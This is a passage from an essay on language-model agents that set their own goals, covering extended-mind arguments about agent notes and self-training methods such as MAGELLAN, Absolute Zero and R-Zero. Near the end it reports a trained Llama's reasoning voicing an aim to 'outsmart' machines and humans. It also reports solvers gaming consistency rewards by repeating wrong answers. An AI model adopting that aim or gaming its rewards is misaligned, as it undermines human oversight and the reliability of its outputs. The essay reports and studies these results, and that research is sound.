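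The objection limits what the deletion experiments can prove. If the researchers had taken away the rock instead of the notes, Agent 2 also could not have built more than two towers, but nobody would conclude that the rock was part of the agent. Deleting something and watching performance fall shows only that the agent depended on it.

Clark judges the notebook by its role in the larger system, not by whether it could think on its own, since a single neuron could not do that either. This distinguishes the note from the rock, because the note stores information that guides the agent's choices, as a remembered fact would, while the rock is one of the things the information is about. But the reply works only if having the right role is enough to make something part of a mind, which Adams and Aizawa deny.

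Adams and Aizawa think a theory of the mind must first explain what makes a process cognitive. The first part of their proposal is that cognition involves content that does not come from convention. The word "dog" means dog because English speakers use it that way, whereas a thought about a dog gets its meaning by some natural process. Clark objects that a person can reason with a mental image of a Venn diagram, whose meaning is conventional. Adams and Aizawa answer that convention fixes the meaning of the circles on paper but may not fix the meaning of the mental image.

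This requirement gives little support to drawing the boundary at a language model's weights. It is unclear whether anything inside a model has content of the required kind. If nothing does, the model by itself fails the test. If something does, reading and using a note also involves such content, and Adams and Aizawa do not require every part of a cognitive process to have it. They could still insist that an unread note is not a belief.

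The second part is that cognition consists of particular kinds of causal process. Human memory follows regular patterns that notebooks lack, such as better recall for the first and last items on a list. Otto has to find the page and read it, while Inga just remembers. Clark replies that processes inside the head also differ greatly from one another, and that he claims only that the notebook plays a similar role to memory.

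Looking and remembering differ less sharply for a language model. Once the scaffold has put a note into the prompt, the model processes it as text in the context window, just as it processes its own reasoning from a minute earlier. The more important causal difference is between text and weights. A boundary drawn around the weights would exclude the notes, but it would also exclude the agent's current train of thought, so it seems too narrow.

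Adams and Aizawa also accept that extended cognition is logically possible, as Piredda (2017) explains in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, and limit their claim to what they regard as a contingent fact about brains and tools. Evidence about human memory therefore cannot settle where a language-model agent ends. Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, attributes much of the dispute to misunderstanding, though he thinks there are also some real disagreements.

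### Notes that work for another model

Clark also discusses the philosopher Martin Davies's objection that other people can read a notebook, whereas nobody else has the same access to a person's beliefs. Clark answers that his memories would still be his even if science found a way for others to read them.

Other models can use an agent's notes. Edy and colleagues used models from three families to make notes for AppWorld, then gave each set to an agent from each family. The first row of the table shows the success rate without notes, and the other rows show the gain in percentage points.

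| Notes | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (success rate, %) | 44.3 | 44.8 | 80.6 |
| Made with GPT models | +15.9 | +16.1 | +8.3 |
| Made with Qwen models | +16.8 | +29.3 | +4.9 |
| Made with DeepSeek models | +11.4 | +14.5 | +3.0 |

GPT-5.4-mini gained 16.8 points from the Qwen notes and 15.9 from notes made with its own family, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-5.4-mini had no part in the practice behind the Qwen notes, so one reading is that this is teaching by text, as when a student learns from a classmate's notes. If notes from another family's practice work as well as notes from the model's own family, they seem to contain information about AppWorld that any competent reader could use, and there is little reason to call them part of the agent.

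On the other reading, the notes are a skill that can be copied, and being easy to copy doesn't make a skill less learned. An engineer could copy the trained robot's weights into a second, identical robot, which would then push blocks well without having practised. We would still say the first robot had learned to push blocks.

The results for Qwen complicate both readings. GPT-5.4-mini and the Qwen agent started at almost the same level, but with the Qwen notes their success rates rose to 61.1 and 74.1 per cent respectively. Because the same text produced different levels of skill, the skill cannot be in the file alone. The Qwen agent also did 13.2 points better with the Qwen notes than with the GPT notes, a gap far larger than the variation between runs. Perhaps the Qwen notes correct mistakes that Qwen models are especially likely to make. If so, they record one learner's weaknesses as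 well as describing the software.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash doesn't fit this pattern, since it gained least from its own family's notes. However, it had less room to improve, and the differences are uncertain. Edy and colleagues made only one set of notes with each family, so some of the variation may come from chance differences in the quality of the notes.

The two readings are compatible if they apply to different agents. The system that practised with Qwen models acquired something lasting by trying tasks and failing at some of them. GPT-5.4-mini received the result through instruction. A successful transfer is evidence that the knowledge is portable, but it doesn't show that the original system failed to learn.

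### Whose goals are they?

Where we draw the agent's boundary affects whether it sets its own goals, as well as whether it has learned. In the main AppWorld experiment with Daedalus, the larger GPT-5.4 set and judged the tasks that GPT-5.4-mini practised. If we count only GPT-5.4-mini as the agent, it resembles the agents in the survey by Colas and colleagues that receive their goals from an experimenter.

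The smaller model's results affected the difficulty of later tasks, but that didn't make the tasks self-set goals. A piano teacher may choose pieces to suit a pupil's progress, and the pupil may work hard at them, but the teacher has still chosen them. The psychological definition of a goal requires commitment, but people can commit to goals that others have set.

When Edy and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini for every role, the notes raised its success rate by 6.9 points instead of 15.9. Using one model throughout does not automatically make the goals its own, since the copy that practises still starts with a separate context and receives the task as an instruction. If shared weights were enough, a request from one company's agent to another company's would count as a self-set goal whenever both used the same model.

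It is easier to attribute the goals to the whole system. Clark's critic Keith Butler argued that a notebook cannot be part of the mind because the brain always makes the final decision. Clark answered that, by the same reasoning, only the frontal lobes would count as the mind if they turned out to make the final decisions. In his view, a goal can belong to a whole system even if only one part selected it. Together, the models in Daedalus set their own tasks, although the researchers decided what the tasks were for.

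Clark and Chalmers suggest that even a desire might extend into another person, such as a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals. The waiter presumably learned these from what the customer ordered and enjoyed. The larger model's tasks reflected what the smaller model could do, but nothing suggests that they reflected anything the smaller model wanted.

Goals can also be stored in files. Suppose an island agent ends a session by writing that it will try to reach the Spire next time. If the files are part of the agent, it resumes its own project in the next session, but if they are not, it starts with an outside suggestion, much like a user's request. Anyone who counts the files as part of the agent when asking whether it has learned should also count them when asking whose goals it is pursuing.

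| What counts as the agent | Island: are the goals its own? | Island: does learning last? | Daedalus: are the practice goals its own? | Daedalus: does learning last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model that acts | Yes, except for plans it reads in the files | No | No | No |
| That model and its notes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, through notes another model wrote |
| The whole system | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the researchers' purpose | Yes |

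## What changes when self-set goals are used to train the weights?

Training on self-set goals avoids the dispute about files, because almost everyone who counts a model as an agent counts its weights as part of the agent. If practising a goal changes a model's weights, the resulting improvement belongs to the model and survives a context reset without notes.

Researchers have combined language models with this kind of practice in three ways. A frozen language model can supply goals and rewards to a separate learner. A language model can select goals from a list and train on them itself. Or it can write its own problems and train on those.

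### Goals from a frozen model

*Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) describes LMA3, an early system that used ChatGPT to invent goals for another learner. The learner acted in a text simulation of a kitchen with seven ingredients and four tools, in 25-step episodes. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, was used for three tasks.

As the relabeller, it read a record of each episode and listed up to ten goals the agent had reached, whether or not the agent had been aiming at them. As the reward function, it judged whether the agent had really reached each goal. After 4,000 episodes it also became the goal generator. It read the previous episode and a list of up to 60 goals the agent had already reached, then combined two to four of them into a harder goal, such as serving a fried potato and a roasted apple on a dining chair.

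The learner was a dictionary rather than a neural network. For each goal, it stored the shortest sequence of actions that had reached it. The kitchen always started in the same state, so replaying a sequence worked. The researchers chose this simple method to keep down the cost of calling ChatGPT. It made LMA3 closer to Voyager's skill library than to a robot with a trained policy.

In 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions, some of which were different wordings for similar behaviour. The researchers also wrote 69 goals that they thought people would care about. When they searched the agent's memory with a perfect detector, they found a working sequence for 98 per cent of these goals on average. A simpler version without the goal generator did just as well. The generator added only slightly to the variety of goals. Putting 11 more imaginative examples in the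 relabeller's prompt added a great deal, so the agent's own goals depended a good deal on a few human suggestions.

ChatGPT set all the goals, but only the dictionary learned. Learning could influence later goals only in the combined system, where the list of mastered goals went back into ChatGPT's prompt.

### A language model that predicts its own progress

In *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), the language model that pursues the goals also learns from them. The paper trains Flan-T5, a small model with 248 million weights, in a text world called Little-Zoo, where it can move to objects, pick them up and combine them. It can grow a lion, for instance, only if the scene contains everything needed for the intermediate steps, including water for growing plants.

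A goal in Little-Zoo is an instruction plus a starting scene. There are about 20 million combinations, most of them impossible. The main experiment used 25,000, of which 80 per cent were impossible, 16 per cent involved picking something up, 3.2 per cent growing a plant, 0.7 per cent growing a herbivore and 0.1 per cent growing a carnivore. The agent was not told which category each goal belonged to.

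Learning progress is hard to measure with so many goals. The agent trained for 500,000 episodes, an average of only 20 attempts per goal. In the earlier block-stacking calculation, chance alone produced differences as large as real improvement when there were 20 attempts. MAGELLAN addresses this by using what the agent learns about one goal to estimate its competence at similar ones. It repeats the following steps.

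1. **Select.** The system picks a goal, usually one on which it predicts high learning progress.
2. **Attempt.** The language model acts until it succeeds or runs out of steps, and the environment reports success or failure.
3. **Train the policy.** Reinforcement learning updates the weights the model uses to act.
4. **Train the predictor.** A second set of adjustable weights, attached to a copy of the same model, learns to predict success from the text of the goal.
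5. **Compare.** The system runs the current predictor and an older version of it on each goal. The difference is its estimate of learning progress.

If C_t(g) is the predicted chance of success on goal g at time t, the estimate is

ALP(g) = |C_t(g) − C_(t−N)(g)|,

where N is the number of predictor updates between the two versions. If the older version predicts 0.30 for a goal and the current one 0.50, the estimated progress is 0.20. The system then selects goals in proportion to these estimates, except that it picks some at random. The random share starts at 100 per cent and falls to 20 per cent.

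The predictor uses the model's internal representation of the goal. Similar goals come to have similar representations, so an outcome on one goal also changes the predictions for goals like it. When Gaven and colleagues kept the language model frozen and trained only the small network on top of it, the predictor worked poorly because the model's existing representations did not capture well enough which goals were alike.

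C can change without the policy improving, because the predictor may have become more accurate about an ability that stayed the same. Gaven and colleagues checked for this by comparing the predictions with direct tests of competence. MAGELLAN's prediction errors were similar to those of methods given expert knowledge about the groups of goals, and it needed no extra test episodes.

They then compared four ways of choosing goals, with eight training runs for each.

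| Method | How it chooses goals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | At random | Did not reach 90 per cent success in every category |
| Online-ALP | By progress, with a separate record for each goal | Did not reach 90 per cent success in every category |
| EK-Online-ALP | By progress, with records for groups defined by experts | Learned fastest |
| MAGELLAN | By predicted progress, without given groups | At least 90 per cent in every category |

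The expert groups helped mainly with exploration. When MAGELLAN picks at random, it picks an impossible goal 80 per cent of the time and a carnivore goal once in 1,000 episodes. EK-Online-ALP first picks one of the five expert groups at random, so it picks a carnivore goal one time in five.

MAGELLAN's predictions also carried over to goals it had never practised. Its average error on these goals was 0.11, compared with 0.09 for the expert groups and 0.53 for Online-ALP, which assigned zero competence to any new goal. When the researchers replaced all the goals midway through training, MAGELLAN could continue with new goals similar to the ones it had been learning.

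This is a closed loop inside a language model, in which practice changes the weights and the change in competence affects which goal comes next. But the model selected its goals from a list and invented none of them, and the environment scored the attempts. Gaven and colleagues also caution against generalising from a small model in a controlled world to open-ended learning outside it.

### Making mastered goals easier to repeat

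A related system, *HERAKLES*, addresses the problem that difficult goals take many steps. Carta, Gaven and colleagues (2025) used Mistral 7B to plan and a much smaller network, with about two million weights, to act. They tested the system in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with MAGELLAN selecting from 17 goals.

At first, the language model can call only on basic actions. Suppose it makes a wooden pickaxe by directing the small network to gather wood, place a table and craft the tool. HERAKLES joins the three action sequences and trains the small network on the combined sequence under the single goal "make a wood pickaxe". Once the network can do this reliably, the language model can call for a pickaxe in one step while pursuing a harder goal. Voyager stored such a skill as a program, whereas HERAKLES trains it into the small network's weights.

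After 250,000 steps, HERAKLES collected four pieces of wood in 91 per cent of attempts, although it had practised collecting only one. The three comparison methods managed 7, 8 and 55 per cent. But a language model that chose every basic action itself made a wooden pickaxe 75 per cent of the time, against 47 per cent for HERAKLES. Carta and colleagues also gave HERAKLES its goals and left goal generation to future work.

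### Models that write their own problems

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both writes problems and solves them, starting from a single program that returns its input. Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output. If the program doubles a number and adds one, for example, the input 3 gives the output 7. The model has to work out the output from the program and input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.

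The model proposes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the correct answer. The system accepts a problem only if the program runs, avoids certain risky software packages and gives the same result twice.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on r̄, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

r_propose = 1 − r̄ if 0 < r̄ < 1, and r_propose = 0 if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1.

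If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, its solve rate is 0.25 and the proposer earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The proposer earns 0.50 if the solver succeeds in four attempts, and 0.875 if it succeeds in only one. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest problems that the solver gets right at least once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as highest for problems of moderate difficulty.

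However, a very hard problem is risky for the proposer, because the solver may fail every time. If the true chance of success is p and the solver makes n independent attempts, the average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With eight attempts, the average reward is 0.29 at p = 0.05, 0.65 at p = 0.25 and 0.50 at p = 0.5. It peaks at p ≈ 0.26, so in practice the reward can favour fairly difficult problems over nearly impossible ones. With 64 attempts, the peak would move to about p = 0.06.

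The reward measures difficulty, which is only a rough guide to how much a problem teaches. If a program scrambles its input so thoroughly that the solver can only guess which of four numbers comes out, the solver will be right about a quarter of the time and may never improve, but the proposer will still receive close to the maximum reward. MAGELLAN would eventually stop favoring such a problem, because it selects goals by how much their success rate is changing.

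Absolute Zero nevertheless improved its models. The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-7B on code and mathematics benchmarks, none of which it trained on directly.

| Version | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Proposer does not read earlier problems | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| Training rewards only the solver | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Full method | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

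Without a reward for the proposer, the model still improved by 5.6 of the 7.0 points. Letting the proposer read earlier problems and asking it for different ones helped more than rewarding it did. Even without the reward, though, the proposer changed as the solver learned, because the two roles share weights.

R-Zero, also from 2025, does without Python. As *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) describes it, a challenger and a solver take turns training, each frozen while the other learns. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer serves as the correct one. The challenger's reward, as *Learning What to Practice* (2026) gives it, is

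r = 1 − 2|v − ½|,

where v is the share of attempts that gave the most common answer. The reward is highest when exactly half of them agree, and R-Zero subtracts a penalty for repetitive questions.

*Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to agents that use tools. A model tries out the tools, then writes a task with four parts: an instruction, a program that checks success, an example solution and three examples of failure. The system keeps the task only if the program accepts the solution and rejects the failures. After training on 800 such tasks, Llama-3.1-8B's average success rate in four environments rose from 12.0 to 23.5 per cent. Over 60 per cent of that gain came from web browsing, where the rate rose from 16.2 to 44.9 per cent. In airline customer service, it rose only from 2.5 to 4.2 per cent.

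A fixed copy of the model wrote the tasks in that experiment, so training changed how well the agent pursued them but not which tasks it received.

| System | Where the goals come from | What checks success | What learns | Does learning affect later goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMA3 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | A dictionary of actions | Yes |
| MAGELLAN | A given list | The environment | The language model | Yes |
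| HERAKLES | A given list | The environment | The language model and a small network | Yes |
| Absolute Zero | The model | Python | The model, in both roles | Yes |
| R-Zero | The challenger | The solver's majority answer | Challenger and solver | Yes |
| Self-Challenging agents | A fixed copy of the model | A program the copy wrote | The agent that attempts the tasks | No |

Later papers extended these methods to new domains and roles. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that search for information. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a coder that draws images for questions about pictures, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) trains only the solver, which is consistent with the small gain Absolute Zero got from rewarding its proposer.

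### Whose purpose does the proposer serve?

Absolute Zero's proposer writes each program itself, but Zhao and colleagues decided what kinds of problem it should write and how to reward it. The proposer is somewhat like a writer who invents every exercise in a textbook after the publisher has commissioned the book and set its difficulty.

The proposer's goals can still count as its own even though its reward comes from outside. An engineer also wrote the rule that makes a robot seek learning progress, and evolution shaped what children enjoy. If any outside influence on an agent's preferences meant that its goals were not its own, neither robots nor children would have goals of their own.

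Training on self-set goals limits an agent's freedom to the extent that the reward does. Absolute Zero's reward doesn't depend on a problem's subject, so the proposer can write about text, triangles or sums of numbers. But it can't pursue a different purpose for long. If it began to favour some kind of easy program, those programs would receive little reward, and training would make them rarer. Agent 9 on the island, by contrast, spent much of its time laying patterns on the ground, and no reward discouraged it. Training can therefore make an agent more competent while narrowing what it is inclined to do.

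The two systems also differ in what they represent. MAGELLAN calculates learning progress each time it selects a goal and uses the result to choose. Absolute Zero's reward affects the proposer only by changing its weights, so the trained proposer may write problems of a suitable difficulty without estimating difficulty. In that case, usefulness to the solver is only a pseudo-goal, like saving fuel in the heating system example.

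### How self-training goes wrong

A model that judges its own work can train itself to repeat mistakes. Majority voting, for example, tends to strengthen whichever answer the model already gives most often. If a model answers a question correctly 40 per cent of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the wrong answer will win a vote among nine attempts about 73 per cent of the time, and training on the result makes that answer more likely. If the model were right 60 per cent of the time, the correct answer would win about 73 per cent of the votes instead.

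Even a fairly accurate reward function can mislead an agent about difficult goals. In a check of 100 episodes, LMA3's reward function labelled 9 per cent of failures as successes and 9 per cent of successes as failures. If an agent reaches some goal in one attempt out of ten, the function will correctly report success in 0.10 × 0.91 = 9.1 per cent of attempts and wrongly report it in 0.90 × 0.09 = 8.1 per cent. Nearly half of the reported successes would then be false. LMA3's rule of keeping the shortest sequence could make this worse, because doing only part of a task usually takes fewer steps.

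According to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), systems such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero improve quickly at first, but often become unstable and collapse after a few rounds, as the proposer increasingly generates problems that are trivial or impossible. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) describes another failure in R-Zero, with models of four and eight billion weights. Early in training, the proposer's questions stopped becoming more diverse in substance, and standard measures of variety in wording did not detect this.

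In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the reward separately from the gate, the filter that selects which problems enter training, to find out what prevents collapse. With a strict gate, training stayed stable under every reward they tried, even one that only measured whether the solver agreed with itself. None of the rewards prevented collapse without the gate.

They also found that giving the proposer access to correct answers could speed up the collapse. A solver rewarded for consistency can earn that reward by giving the same wrong answer every time, and clean problems help it reach that point faster. PREPING needed filtering too, since practice on self-set tasks helped the agent only when a validator kept lessons from impossible tasks out of its notes. But someone can delete a faulty note from its file, whereas faulty training is harder to undo because its effects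 are spread across the weights.

The need for reliable checks keeps these systems in narrow domains. Absolute Zero accepts only programs that give the same output every time. MAGELLAN and HERAKLES rely on small simulated worlds with a built-in success signal. An agent whose goal was to make a more beautiful constellation out of cubes would have no comparable score to train on, so training would favour the goals that are easiest to check.

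Self-training may also affect safety. Zhao and colleagues found that a Llama model trained with their method sometimes produced worrying text while reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart" intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. Such text does not show that the model had that aim, but they conclude that such systems still need oversight. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) also warns that closed-loop training can weaken a model's safety.

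### Learning after deployment without forgetting

All of these systems trained in research settings. Unlike an agent with frozen weights, a deployed agent that trained on its own projects would also risk catastrophic forgetting, which *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines as a loss of performance on earlier tasks after training on new data. Even in Absolute Zero, where most scores rose, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 73.2 to 71.3 per cent on one programming benchmark.

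In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) introduced SEAL, which trains a model to write its own study material. The model read a passage and wrote out its implications. The system fine-tuned the model on this text, called a "self-edit", and then asked it questions without showing the passage again. Self-edits that led to better answers earned a reward, so the model learned to write more useful ones. Accuracy rose from 33.5 to 47.0 per cent, slightly higher than with study material from the much larger GPT-4.1.

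In a second experiment, the model chose how to transform a few examples of a visual puzzle and which training settings to use. Its self-edits led to a correct answer 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent before it learned to write them and zero when it saw the examples only in context. The test covered only eight puzzles, with five self-edits each, and the researchers picked puzzles the model could solve with the right training.

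SEAL's weights retain what the model studies, but the researchers, rather than the model, chose the passages, the puzzles, and the questions that determined the reward. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle change any part of a system, but that SEAL limits it to training data and settings.

Another method turns in-context learning into a change of weights. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher reads a task x together with an expert's demonstration c, while the student reads only the task. Training reduces the difference between their answers:

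L(θ) = D_KL(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c)).

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the student, which doesn't see the demonstration, behaves exactly like the teacher, which does. Shenfeld and colleagues got better results by swapping the two distributions in the divergence. The student learns from its own answers, which keeps the training close to what the model already does.

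In one test, Qwen-2.5-7B chose the correct software tool for 42 per cent of requests, while the teacher, with a suitable demonstration in context, chose correctly every time. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations. Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined once the model began learning the next, but self-distillation preserved all three.

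An autotelic agent could use the same method with its own successes as the demonstrations. After finding a recipe, for example, it could train until it no longer needed to read the recipe. But its mistakes would become just as permanent. If agent 12 had distilled its note about jumping, it would have carried the false belief into every session, and the researchers could not have removed it by deleting a line of text. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by using expert demonstrations.

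In 2025, Google researchers proposed a more radical change called Nested Learning, which treats a model as a set of parts that learn at different speeds, so that some can adapt quickly while others preserve older knowledge. They built a prototype called Hope and tested it with up to 1.3 billion weights, mainly on language and memory tasks. Nested Learning may let models keep learning after deployment, but the tests did not involve an agent that sets its own goals.

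### From one version to the next

A developer can also save records of deployed use and train a later model on them. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would train new models on chats and coding sessions from its consumer products if users allowed it, but that the change did not apply to its commercial services. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed training on ChatGPT conversations unless individual users opted out, and excluded business data by default. Even when a developer has permission to use a session, it may not train on it, or the session may have no noticeable effect on training.

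One project could have a tiny effect on the weights. In Szeider's experiment, o3 saved about 19,000 characters per run, or roughly 5,000 tokens, which would be one part in two billion of a hypothetical 10-trillion-token training set. A developer could give the project far more influence by selecting it for fine-tuning, but then the developer would be deciding which of the agent's projects were worth learning from.

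Suppose a developer trains a new model on the ant project, and the new model becomes better at designing search algorithms. This doesn't complete the loop for o3, whose weights remain the same. The new model has learned from a goal that another model pursued. It is in the same position as GPT-5.4-mini when it read notes from Qwen models' practice.

The loop can close only across a series of models. One version's projects would have to improve the next version's abilities, and those abilities would have to influence which projects the next version chose. Suppose the new model invented better search algorithms because it had learned from the ants, and its records then helped to train another model. The series would then be developing through goals its members had set.

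R-Zero already works somewhat like this, since each round of training produces a solver with new weights. It seems natural to call these solvers stages of one agent, because each starts from the weights of the last and learns mainly from the system's own questions. The successor to a commercial model may instead start from fresh weights and learn mostly from other people's writing, which a developer chooses. The more closely its training fits this description, the less reason there is to treat the two versions as one agent that has learned from its own goals.
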